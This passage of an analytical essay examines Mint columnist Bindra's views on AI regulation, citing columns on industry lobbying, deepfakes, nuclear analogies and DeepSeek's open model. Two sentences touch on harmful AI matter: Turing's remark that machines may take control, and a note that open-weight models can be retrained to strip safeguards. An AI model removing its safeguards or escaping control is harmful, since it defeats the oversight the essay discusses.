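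Bindra has drawn little on Western arguments about catastrophe. His January 2025 column on DeepSeek cited Alan Turing for a test of machine intelligence and William Stanley Jevons for an effect of falling prices. Turing also spoke about control, saying in a 1951 talk that people should expect machines to take control at some stage.

On the podcast, Bindra gave two reasons for hope. The first was that AI's creators were asking for regulation, sometimes "begging" for it, which he thought had happened only once before, with nuclear technology. In *How to govern the AI industry must be accorded high priority*, another Mint columnist drew the opposite conclusion from these requests, comparing the AI companies with the big telecom companies of 20 years earlier, which spread fear to keep out new competitors. The columnist also pointed out that a company truly worried about its product could stop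 developing it. Earlier in the podcast, Bindra had himself called generative AI an "incumbent game", in which the companies with the most computing power, data and talent were pulling ahead, but he did not connect this with their requests for regulation.

His second reason was that people began discussing AI regulation at once, whereas he said nobody talked about regulating social media in its first few years. He would let a teenager use ChatGPT but keep them away from Instagram, and he expected humanity to "muddle through" better than it had with some earlier technologies. The discussion of AI regulation has since lost some of its force. In another Mint column, *Soft-pedalling AI regulation is like playing with fire*, Olson (2025) recalls that Rishi Sunak organised the first AI Safety Summit as British prime minister in 2023. Two years later, he told her that the right thing was "not to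 regulate", because AI companies were letting British researchers test their models, which Olson notes they had volunteered to do.

Bindra also said that the guardrails that reassured him were in most models, "at least the non open source ones". About six months later, he praised DeepSeek for bringing an open model almost level with the closed ones, and told India to follow the cheaper path. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to remove its safeguards, so by his own reasoning this advice carries a risk. The risk may be worth taking for cheap AI that no foreign government can switch off.

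The nuclear comparison led two other Mint writers to a darker view. In May, Nageswaran and Tripathi (2023) had argued in *Artificial vs human intelligence* that humans would probably outlive the predicted AI doomsdays. In August, after the film *Oppenheimer* came out, they returned to the risk of extinction. V. Anantha Nageswaran was then the Indian government's chief economic adviser, so this was not a fringe concern at Mint. Bindra took a more mixed lesson from the same history. He said treaties and inspectors had so far prevented another Hiroshima, but fear had also held back nuclear power and so hastened global warming.

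By 2026 he had a clearer position on the law. He told Ranjan that India should strictly regulate "known evils" such as deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of real people) rather than attempt one broad AI law, which could never cover everything. He also wanted public education like the campaigns against smoking. He doubted that deepfakes had changed many votes in India's last general election, but wanted tough rules anyway. He said that Indians are among the people least concerned about AI ethics, so an Indian government may feel little pressure to act before something goes wrong.

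Regulating one harm at a time suits deepfakes, because people have seen them and agree that they are bad. It would also spare Indian companies a long law full of guesses about the future. But it does not suit a loss of control over AI, which has to be prevented before anyone has seen it. Bindra told the podcast that the creators of nuclear technology asked for rules only after Hiroshima.
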